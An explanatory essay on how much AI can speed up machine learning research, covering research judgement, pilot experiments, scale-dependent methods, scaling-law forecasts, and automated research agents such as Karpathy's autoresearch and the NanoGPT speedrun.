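# How far AI can speed up machine learning research when progress depends on choosing the right methods

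## How machine learning research is done and where judgement enters

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn abilities from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Most current research concerns large language models. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes them by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. The largest training runs use many thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months.

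Researchers cannot yet deduce from theory which design, data or training procedure will give the best model, so they experiment. They test many ideas with few resources, then commit far more to the few that look best. The work takes computing power and labour, meaning the hours that people or AI systems put into writing code, running it and watching it. It also takes research judgement, the ability to choose problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions from results, which many researchers call "research taste". AI systems now write most of the code at leading laboratories. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work was coding and on what else has to happen before an idea is used in a finished model.

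### One idea, from proposal to training run

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Dozens of attention "heads" search that text in parallel, and the computer must store a set of numbers for each head and each earlier token (a word or piece of a word). For an 8-billion-parameter model with 8,192 tokens of text, these numbers take up 4 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained its small model SmolLM3. A researcher might propose that every four heads share one set of numbers, an idea that is now common practice. This would cut the memory to 1 gigabyte, but the researcher wouldn't yet know whether it would make the model worse.

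The proposal itself takes little time and almost no computing power, and depends almost entirely on judgement. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reported interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Six of them stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important to a project, though their descriptions suggested that these steps take few hours. The hard part is deciding what to leave out, because a model has many components, changes to them interact, and no team can test them all. Hugging Face advises skipping any change that would help neither the model's intended use nor its training, since testing an irrelevant choice, however well the test is run, wastes as much compute as a careless test of an important one.

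Writing the code is mostly labour. Owen divides it into building a first working version, making it efficient and debugging it. One participant had spent at least a month writing variants of sparse attention, another way to make attention more efficient. A second estimated that debugging, loosely defined, took about 70% of coding time. Coding also requires some experimental judgement, the part of research judgement that concerns designing experiments and interpreting results for a given problem. For example, sharing the store removes parameters from the model, so a fair comparison requires adding some back elsewhere, perhaps with an extra layer, to keep the two versions about the same size.

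The next step is a pilot experiment, a small trial run meant to predict how a method will do at larger scale. Hugging Face's standard pilot trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight Nvidia H100 GPUs about a day and a half, or 12 GPU-days. Computers do nearly all the work at this step. Noam Shazeer, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that his ideal was to have an idea in the morning and code and first results within a day, which he thought achievable at small scale. Large experiments take more human labour, and one of Owen's participants kept a big spreadsheet just to schedule training jobs. Researchers use their judgement before the pilot starts, when they decide how small it can be and still predict results at larger scale. Some of the pilots for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, used a model with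 3 billion.

Suppose the version with shared stores scores half a point lower on the tests. That could be noise, a bug, or a real loss that the saved memory outweighs. Interpreting the result takes hardly any compute, but it is easy to get wrong. The obvious measure, the model's error in predicting text, can mislead. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower error than training on web pages, because the next word is easier to guess, without necessarily giving a more capable model. Bugs make interpretation harder still. According to Shazeer, most bugs do nothing, some make the model worse, and some make it better. One of Owen's participants expected the same problem with AI assistants: if an assistant reports that a new design failed, it may be unclear whether the design failed or the assistant made a mistake in the code.

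Ideas that survive go to a larger test. Epoch AI notes that people in the industry often call such preparatory experiments "derisking runs". For SmolLM3, the larger test involved training the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the 11 trillion in the final run. Hugging Face treats a change as safe to adopt if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as lower memory use, without hurting performance beyond an acceptable limit, which someone has to set. In the company's experience, a method that does harm at small scale can be ruled out, while one that helps needs longer tests on models closer to the final one. Ruling out methods at small scale risks discarding any technique whose advantage first appears at large scale.

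Method choice means deciding which technique to develop further or use in a large training run. It is the judgement that commits the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty tasks in the work of a leading laboratory, uses the decision whether to scale up a training recipe as its example of a task that needs "taste".

The last step is to include the idea in a major run with everything else that looked good. Shazeer said that improvements fail to work well together half the time. His colleague Jeff Dean added that most ideas never get that far because their first experiments disappoint. The main run of SmolLM3 used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 11,520 GPU-days, as much as 960 of the pilots described above. People still have to watch the run and repair it, but they have already made the important decisions.

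Real projects are less orderly than this. Owen's participants said that a bug or an odd result in the middle of an experiment starts a smaller round of hypotheses and tests, and that researchers move back and forth between the steps.

### What a wrong choice costs

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model, small by current standards. An unexpected problem at scale forced its team to restart the main training run after 1 trillion tokens. The restart and debugging took 1,920 GPU-days, as much as 160 pilot runs.

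A hypothetical example shows how much compute better choices can save. Suppose a laboratory can test methods only at full scale, each trial uses 100 GPU-days, and the trials are independent. If each trial has a chance *p* of success, the laboratory needs 1/*p* trials on average to find a method that works. A researcher who succeeds 20% of the time needs an average of 5 trials, or 500 GPU-days. One who picks better candidates and succeeds 40% of the time needs an average of 2.5 trials, or 250 GPU-days. Doubling the success rate therefore has the same effect on the average number of working methods found as doubling the experiment compute (the computing power used to try ideas). The better researcher has a compute multiplier of 2, meaning that this researcher reaches the same result with half the experiment compute. Luck also matters, since the weaker researcher has a 33% chance of finding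 nothing in five trials, compared with 8% for the better one.

Small pilot experiments can raise the success rate of full-scale trials. If 20% of ideas are good and a full trial takes 100 GPU-days, a laboratory without pilots uses 500 GPU-days per success. Suppose it adds a pilot that takes 5 GPU-days, passes 80% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 30% of the bad ones. Of every 100 ideas, 16 good and 24 bad ones go through, so 40% of full trials succeed. Each success now takes about 281 GPU-days, 31 for pilots and 250 for full trials. The size of the gain depends on how well the pilot separates good ideas from bad ones. The pilot also rejects one good idea in five, and this loss goes unrecorded because nobody learns what the rejected method would have done.

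The example is too simple, because success comes in degrees and a good researcher learns from a failed trial, so the next attempt is not independent of the last. Still, spending figures suggest that companies spend heavily on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The remainder includes experiments, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released. The estimates also have wide error margins.

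By contrast, SmolLM3's main run took 63% of the compute that Hugging Face counted, and the hundred-odd experiments and the restart took the other 37%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which cover whole companies rather than a single project. But Hugging Face began with a standard architecture and a recipe that had already worked on a smaller model, and a team that builds on other people's successful choices has fewer of its own to make. Denain and Wu expected the same of companies behind the frontier, but their data supported this for MiniMax and not for Z.ai.

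Epoch AI has suggested that companies with the largest training runs tend to keep to proven methods, because a failed gamble costs them many times more than it would cost a smaller rival. If so, some good methods go untried at scale because nobody can be sure beforehand that they will work.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen's interviews are now useful mainly as history, because they took place when AI assistants mostly completed lines of code. He asked the eight participants what AI would automate in their work over the next five years. Two expected agents that would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two thought AI would help with routine programming but do little for research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

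They disagreed far less about the order in which tasks would be automated. All eight expected coding and debugging to be automated first, and none expected automation to reach creating hypotheses or analysing results within the five years. Their reasons included AI's unreliability, its shallow reasoning and its trouble with anything far from its training data. Three also raised compute as an obstacle, because a laboratory might prefer to use its spare GPUs for experiments if agents turned out to need a lot of compute.

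Owen's sample of eight people was small, and some of them came through existing contacts. But later developments in coding have supported the two optimists, well before the five years were up. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said his colleagues already used code-writing models in their research. He expected them to start relying on such models to improve components of Gemini, at least in experiments.

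Owen also asked what would follow if an agent could carry out a well-defined experiment without help, such as replacing a model's attention mechanism and measuring the result. Five participants expected a large effect, and one of them said it would automate 60% of their time. Three expected little effect, and one of them put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". The two participants most pessimistic about automation in general also doubted that solving such tasks would speed research up much. Owen observed that these two could have agreed with everyone else about AI's future abilities and still disagreed about how useful those abilities would be.

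### Speeding up part of the work

Simple arithmetic explains much of that disagreement. People often confuse three quantities. Task speedup is how many times faster a single task is done with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful work a researcher does with AI than without it. R&D speedup is how many times faster a whole laboratory's research and development advances. A tenfold speedup in writing code does not imply a tenfold researcher uplift or a tenfold R&D speedup.

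Suppose that AI makes a share *f* of a researcher's work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *f*) for the unchanged part and *f*/*s* for the accelerated part. The total speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If half of a researcher's work goes ten times faster, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, making the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the other half would remain, so the researcher could be at most twice as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

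| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Making 90% of the work twice as fast gives the same overall speedup as making half of it ten times as fast. For Owen's participants, the share of work sped up mattered more than how much faster it became. The one who expected to hand over work that took 60% of their time could get a speedup of at most 2.5 times. The pessimist's upper bound, a speedup of 20 to 50%, corresponds to fully automating between a sixth and a third of the work. Saving five days in a sixty-day project gives a speedup of 1.09 times, however good the agent is.

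The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, but people do more of a task when it takes less effort. A researcher who used to test four variants of a method by hand may test forty once an agent writes the code. The tenfold speedup is real, but the extra thirty-six variants did not seem worth the trouble before. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguished between uplift on a person's old tasks, uplift on the new tasks and uplift in the value of the work, and showed that the three can differ widely when people reallocate their time. For the same reason, METR (2026) tried to measure speed separately from value in a survey of technical workers. Researcher uplift measures useful work, so it is closer to value than to speed.

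The formula is also hard to apply to parallel work, because it adds up tasks as if a person did them one after another. A researcher can now start several agents and read a paper while they run. When METR (2026) tried to time software developers in a new experiment, the measurements were unreliable for those who ran several agents at once.

The accelerated part of the work is also not always separate from the rest. One of Owen's participants argued that writing the code for a new method yourself, and seeing every decision it involves, is part of understanding the result. If that is right, handing the coding to AI makes interpreting the result slower or worse, and the (1 − *f*) term in the formula grows.

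When the analysis moves from one researcher to a whole laboratory, computing power also matters, and economists account for it with production functions that take both labour and compute as inputs. Suppose the GPUs in the invented laboratory with its 100 GPU-day trials are already busy day and night, and AI makes each researcher 1.8 times as fast at preparing trials. The queue for the GPUs gets longer, but if the hit rate stays at 20%, the laboratory finds no more working methods per month. If the researchers use the time they save to choose better trials, and the hit rate rises to 40%, the laboratory finds twice as many working methods on the same GPUs.

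## Methods whose benefit appears only at large scale

Pilot experiments save compute only if good ideas already look good in small runs. A scale-dependent method is one whose advantage grows, or first appears, with more compute, so a laboratory that ranks ideas by pilot results will tend to undervalue it.

### Two curves that cross

Researchers usually compare methods by their loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Loss tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time training compute grows tenfold. Suppose that two invented methods follow these curves, where *C* is training compute measured in pilots:

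loss of A = 3.0 × *C*^(−0.05)

loss of B = 3.3 × *C*^(−0.06)

| Compute (pilots) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Compute A needs to match B, as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 2.36 |

In the pilot, method B does 10% worse than method A, which could match B's result with about a seventh of the compute. The curves meet where 1.1 × *C*^(−0.01) = 1, which gives *C* = 1.1^100, or about 13,800 times the pilot's compute. At a million times the pilot's compute, B is ahead with 1.44 to A's 1.50 (lower is better), and A would need more than twice as much compute as B to match it.

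The better method depends on the compute budget. If the pilot takes 12 GPU-days, as Hugging Face's did, a run at the scale where B overtakes A takes about 166,000 GPU-days, 14 times the main run of SmolLM3. A company training at SmolLM3's scale should therefore choose A, while one whose runs use a million times the pilot's compute should choose B.

Repeating the pilot doesn't help, because B loses every time. The trend is more informative, because B's deficit shrinks from 10% at 1 pilot to 5% at 100 pilots. But the crossing point is very sensitive to the slopes. If the exponents differ by 0.008 instead of 0.010, the curves cross at about 149,000 pilots, and if they differ by 0.012, at about 2,800. An error of less than 1% in measuring the loss at 100 pilots is enough to cause either mistake.

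Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found experimentally that unfiltered training data can overtake filtered data as compute increases. Developers normally filter web text heavily before training on it, and one standard procedure kept only 2.1% of the researchers' sample. They took about 670 million tokens of raw web text, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each of the six datasets, repeating the text as often as necessary. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with the most compute. In a 15-million-parameter model, it would probably never have overtaken four of the five filtered versions. In models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five once training went on long enough.

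The same researchers estimated that, with a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text would start to outperform training on filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). That is roughly 10,000 times the compute of current large runs, so pil ​ots that favour filtering are correct for now.

A method's benefit can also shrink as scale increases. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good in small runs but not in large ones. Researchers discover this when they test such a method at larger scale, but they never run that test on a method they wrongly rejected after its pilot.

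### Where the efficiency gains came from

This matters more if many important methods are scale-dependent. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter gave a reason to suspect that they are common. It guessed that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not very different. The review considered two explanations: a few methods whose benefit grew with the size of training runs, and better data.

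The main evidence on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain an estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate assumed steady exponential progress and was based on Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which credited the transformer with almost two years' worth of progress.

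Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) from after each block to before it, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of those adjustments, changed the result by less than 5%.

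Multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's, gave a predicted total of 21.7 times. The measured total was 7.9 times because the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for changes the team could not test well, including better data, raised the total to about 76 times. Small experiments therefore left a factor of about 290 unexplained, which is more than half of the estimated progress on a logarithmic scale.

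The team then trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time) at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. As compute grew, the part of the loss that a model can reduce fell faster for transformers, with an exponent of 0.093, than for LSTMs, with 0.067. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target loss and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. A transformer with early versions of four components scaled almost as well as the modern one, so the later refinements seem to give about the same benefit at any size.

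The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues published the first rule in 2020, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with the "Chinchilla" rule, which uses more text. Later work traced the error in the first rule partly to the small size of the models used to derive it. The two rules give similar results at about 10^20 FLOP and diverge above that, so developers who followed the first one trained large models on too little text.

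An extrapolation to typical 2023 compute budgets of about 10^22 FLOP gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 2017 budgets, the same extrapolation gives only about 77-fold for the transformer. Much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries may have been one discovery whose benefit grew as companies used more compute.

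These totals are very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs, and reaching 2023 budgets requires extrapolating the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves fixed to a measured point, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. The total was above 20,000 times in the version of the study that Epoch AI reviewed and 6,930 in the one Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference. The share that depends on scale has been more stable, at close to 90% in both the conference version and the current one. It would fall if better tuning improved the LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less at scale.

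Gundlach and colleagues' estimate could also be too low, because it counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant gain of 2 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates 20 times at 10^20 FLOP.

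### The case for better data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues instead that most of the progress comes from changes in training data. Millidge points out that Qwen3 (2025) has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. He attributes the difference to training data that is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. He acknowledges that the argument rests on his experience in the field, and proposes checking it by training both old and new designs on both old and new data.

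In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

This conflicts less with the MIT study by Gundlach and colleagues than it seems to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest gain in the MIT study. The MIT team trained every model on the same dataset, so they could not measure gains from data. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit unusually from clean data, as the work on raw web text would suggest. They add that much research on model design helps keep very large runs stable, a benefit that small experiments don't show.

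Both explanations are probably partly right. Epoch AI's reviewer thought so too, and noted that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. The overall rate of progress is also uncertain. The reviewer guessed tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, and the error bars of the published estimates ran from 1.1 to 300 times.

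### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers know about these problems and rarely rely on a single pilot. The simplest precaution is to test a method at several sizes and see whether its advantage grows or shrinks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this to test whether normalisation should come before or after each block of a transformer, a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. They trained models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute for all 1,535 runs as for five runs at a billion parameters. Normalising before each block scaled better over the tested range, which agrees with current practice.

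Even here, the choice did not rest on the data alone. When the researchers extrapolated the two curves separately, normalising afterwards eventually did better, at sizes they had not tested. When they assumed that both designs approach the same lowest possible loss, normalising first stayed ahead. They preferred normalising first partly because normalising afterwards was harder to tune at every size, which is as much a practical judgement as a measurement.

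The best choice can also change between nearby model sizes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better after 36 passes through a small dataset than after 24, while a model with 80 million parameters did better after 24.

Fitting a curve to the results, usually called a scaling law, lets researchers predict the loss of a run they have not done. A common form is

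loss = *E* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The other constants come from the fit. At large scale the last two terms shrink and *E* dominates the prediction, but small runs say little about *E*. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate samples of 128 runs per size and got curves that agreed near the data and spread apart beyond it. They also needed careful tuning of each small model before any reliable curve appeared.

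*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such forecasts, tests predictions at 20 times the compute of the largest run a forecaster may use. No combination of search strategy and fitting method was best for both language models and models that link images to text. The factor of 20 is much smaller than the factor of 13,800 in the invented example.

Loss is also only a proxy for ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training dataset looked better. Loss comparisons are much safer when the training data stays fixed, so the most reliable way of predicting large runs works for changes to the model but not to the data. Forecasts are therefore weakest for data changes, which are the most important ones to predict if better data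 is the main source of progress.

The third precaution is to use a rule to adjust settings from small models for large ones, because tuning the largest runs by trial and error is too expensive. Poor settings can make a good method's benefit seem to depend on model size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten new optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when settings were adjusted correctly for each size. With incorrect adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared.

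The two studies used different setups, so the cause of the earlier decline is still unclear. But small mistakes in settings can have an effect this large. With an exponent of 0.05, as for method A above, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute, which is larger than many of the gains researchers are trying to measure.

Rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones have limits too. The best-known rule, muP, adjusts the learning rate as a network gets wider. Qiu and colleagues found that the best rate could still drift at realistic widths for some optimizers, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer training runs need lower rates even when the rule works across widths. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues argue in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) that muP's assumptions hold only briefly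 at the start of training. After that, they say, weight decay, a separate setting that keeps parameters small, is mainly what lets the learning rate transfer. If so, muP has often worked for reasons other than its theory, which makes it harder to predict where it will fail.

### Research with small experiments only

An AI that can run only small experiments would still find useful methods. Better normalisation, better optimizers and the transformer all showed benefits in models with a few million parameters. There is good evidence that small runs understate the benefits of some methods, but much less evidence that major advances have looked worse than their rivals in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that this happens, and raw web text is the clearest example discussed here.

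Even if small experiments only underestimate a method's benefit, they can send research in the wrong direction. The MIT study estimates that a decade of progress in methods produced only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP. An AI working at that scale would have had little reason to prefer the transformer to several modest improvements combined, and noise could easily hide a method's small initial gain. Forethought argues that larger experiments reduce the research judgement needed, because a method that is 100 times better stands out even when implemented badly. By the same argument, an AI with little compute needs better judgement than one that can test its ideas at full scale.

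Some methods can hardly be tested at small scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced much of the recent progress in reasoning, rewards a model for solving a problem, so a model too weak to solve any has nothing to learn from. Epoch AI's reviewer thought reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

Cheap AI labour helps most with the precautions. Agents can set up and check 1,535 small runs far more easily than a person can, and they can tune each model size properly. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by testing. Automated researchers would still have to decide which small-scale results to trust at larger scale.

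AI agents would also have to choose experiments that help predict the results of larger runs. One search strategy in *ScAn-Bench* concentrated on settings that already looked good. It found strong results early, but its narrow sample gave poor predictions of the best model size at higher compute. An agent that pursues the best score in each small run could make the same mistake.

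## Automated tuning of small language models

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and evaluates machine learning experiments with little or no human help. It is easiest to use on a model that trains in minutes and has a single score to improve. The agent can then make progress even if nearly every trial fails, because each one takes only minutes. Several projects in 2026 tested how much progress agents can make this way, and whether many quick trials can replace research judgement.

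### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent tune a language model about the size of GPT-2. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, all of which the agent may change. The third contains plain-language instructions that a person writes and revises for the agent.

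In each trial, the agent edits the training file and trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, not counting start-up. The program measures the model's error in bits per byte on text not used for training. A lower score is better, and counting by bytes keeps scores comparable between models with different vocabularies. Karpathy's announcement, reposted by Garry's List, describes the agent building up a series of saved improvements to the file. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) calls this greedy hill-climbing, because the agent keeps a change only if the score strictly improves.

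The time limit affects what the agent can discover. A change that makes each training step faster lets the model train on more text in five minutes, so the agent gets credit for efficient code as well as for better learning. A change that would improve results only in a longer run looks like a failure.

Karpathy had spent months tuning this setup by hand before leaving an agent to work on it for one night. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found small adjustments he had missed, including some that affect one another. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that in a search of about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. They included new constants for the AdamW optimizer, an extra multiplier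 inside the attention mechanism, and different random seeds.

About one in 35 of the 700 trials succeeded. At five minutes each, 35 trials take less than three GPU-hours, and all 700 take about 2.4 GPU-days, a fifth of the compute used by one standard Hugging Face pilot.

The random seeds point to a weakness in the rule for keeping changes. A seed sets the arbitrary starting values of a run, so a new one changes the score without improving the method. Suppose that all 700 changes were useless and every score, including the baseline, was a random draw from the same distribution. The *n*th trial would then have a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of giving the best score so far, and the agent would keep about six changes by luck on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701). Luck probably doesn't explain most of Karpathy's result, though, because he reported that the adjustments added up and also improved nanochat,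 a separate codebase for training small chat models.

Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists, and that those at major laboratories trust their intuition too much. The overnight run supports this for tuning, where dozens of settings interact and a person can keep track of only a few combinations. It is much weaker evidence about choosing a research direction, since Karpathy did not consider the changes novel research and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

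### Agents that share their results

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether such agents do more than adjust numbers. They gave each agent one part of the training recipe, such as the optimizer or the data, and had all the agents read a shared record of earlier trials. People set up the tasks, roles and checks, then did not intervene.

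| Task | Starting score | Final score | Change | Trials | Improvements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: lowest error from a language model of at most 16 MB, trained for 10 minutes on eight GPUs | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12: highest score on a set of language tests after a fixed training budget | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: shortest time to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | 26.36 s | 25.15 s | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

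The percentages are not comparable across tasks because they measure different things and the agents had different starting points. In Parameter Golf, the agents began from the best public entry, which left little room for improvement, while in NanoChat they began from the standard recipe.

The agents kept 45 of 1,197 trials, or 3.8%, which is close to autoresearch's rate. Another 592 ran properly but didn't improve the score. The other 560, almost half, crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. These failures had some value, because later agents could read what had gone wrong.

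In NanoChat, an agent responsible for systems noticed that some attention layers were using slow code and moved them to a faster routine. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, and the score rose. A search over a fixed list of settings could not have produced the faster code. Ning and colleagues counted 157 trials (13.1% of the total) of changes to the model's architecture, such as a gate on the output of each attention head. They treat this as a lower bound on structural changes, because agents in other roles also rewrote code. But they add that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer was when it first appeared.

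Comparison runs on Parameter Golf, with 200 trials each, measured the effects of the roles and the shared record separately. Ten specialists reduced the error by 0.73%, ten identical agents by 0.60%, and a single agent by 0.52%. Agents without the record reduced it by only 0.33% and found 3 improvements, while the specialists found 16. Each figure comes from one run, so the gap between specialists and identical agents could be chance. The record had a larger effect. Agents chose better changes when they knew what had already failed, so the search was more than blind trial and error.

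### Search habits and wasted trials

Zou and colleagues tested which search strategies work best. They gave six research agents the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor and 18 tasks, so that only the strategy differed. In each task, the agent had to improve a published method in an area such as privacy, fairness or continual learning. Every agent had 100 trials per task, each taking at most 40 minutes on one GPU, and repeated each task three times. The agents saw scores on validation data only, and the final score came from separate test data.

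The AI Scientist v2, which explores a tree of alternatives and keeps a written journal, came first of the six systems, with an average improvement of 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst possible score to the best. Autoresearch, the simplest system, reached 0.192. AIRA, whose tree search has the strongest theoretical basis, came last.

Successful runs tended to improve early, move far from the original code and concentrate on a few directions. Success was not significantly associated with the number of distinct kinds of solution, or with the number of tokens or hours used. The link with early improvement comes partly from how it was measured, because one of the measures averages the best score so far, which is high whenever the final score is high. The result for tokens and hours doesn't show that extra trials are useless, since every agent had 100 trials.

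Greedy search did best on tasks where many small changes helped and got stuck where few did. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts greedily and explores several branches once progress stops. It beat all six other agents, but it had the advantage of using a rule derived from the same 18 tasks.

Badly organised searches waste many of their trials. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, by Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), examined two tree-search agents, AIDE and ML-Master, on nine prediction tasks using tabular data. Only 54.7% of AIDE's attempted solutions ran without an error. Branches of the search did not share information about errors, so the agent kept solving the same problems, and 46% of the bugs it encountered were repeats. The agents also stopped before tuning their settings, kept pursuing dead ends, and ignored their own data analysis.

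A shared list of known bugs and fixes cut the rate of repeated bugs to 7.8% and raised the share of working solutions to 79.0%. Across 90 runs, AIDE's gold medals, awarded for scores in the top 10% of human entrants, rose from 22 to 38. Instructions to tune settings improved its scores on seven of the nine tasks. These results all used GPT-5-mini, a small model, and stronger models may make fewer such mistakes. Still, the gains came without any change to the model, so early results from research agents partly reflect poor tracking of known bugs and fixes.

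### Small adjustments and new ideas

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a direct comparison between agents and people. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight H100 GPUs. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

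The classification has four levels. A shallow change adjusts a setting or installs a newer library. A moderate change adapts a known technique and takes expertise. A deep change is a novel idea or an unexpected use of an idea from another field. A breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely. The Muon optimizer is classed as a breakthrough. It came from original work on the speedrun and cut the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it for models as large as Kimi K2.

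Shallow and moderate changes produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. On this task, careful work with known techniques mattered far more than invention. However, most of the early records came from importing or adapting methods that researchers had invented outside the contest. After the first 20 records, a third of the changes were inventions.

Four records credit both an AI agent and a person. One agent combined two GPU operations into one, and another found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed by people, for months. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. Recent human records were often similar, and nobody knows how many failed attempts came before the four successes or how much the human partners guided them. These cases therefore can't show that agents have fewer deep ideas than people.

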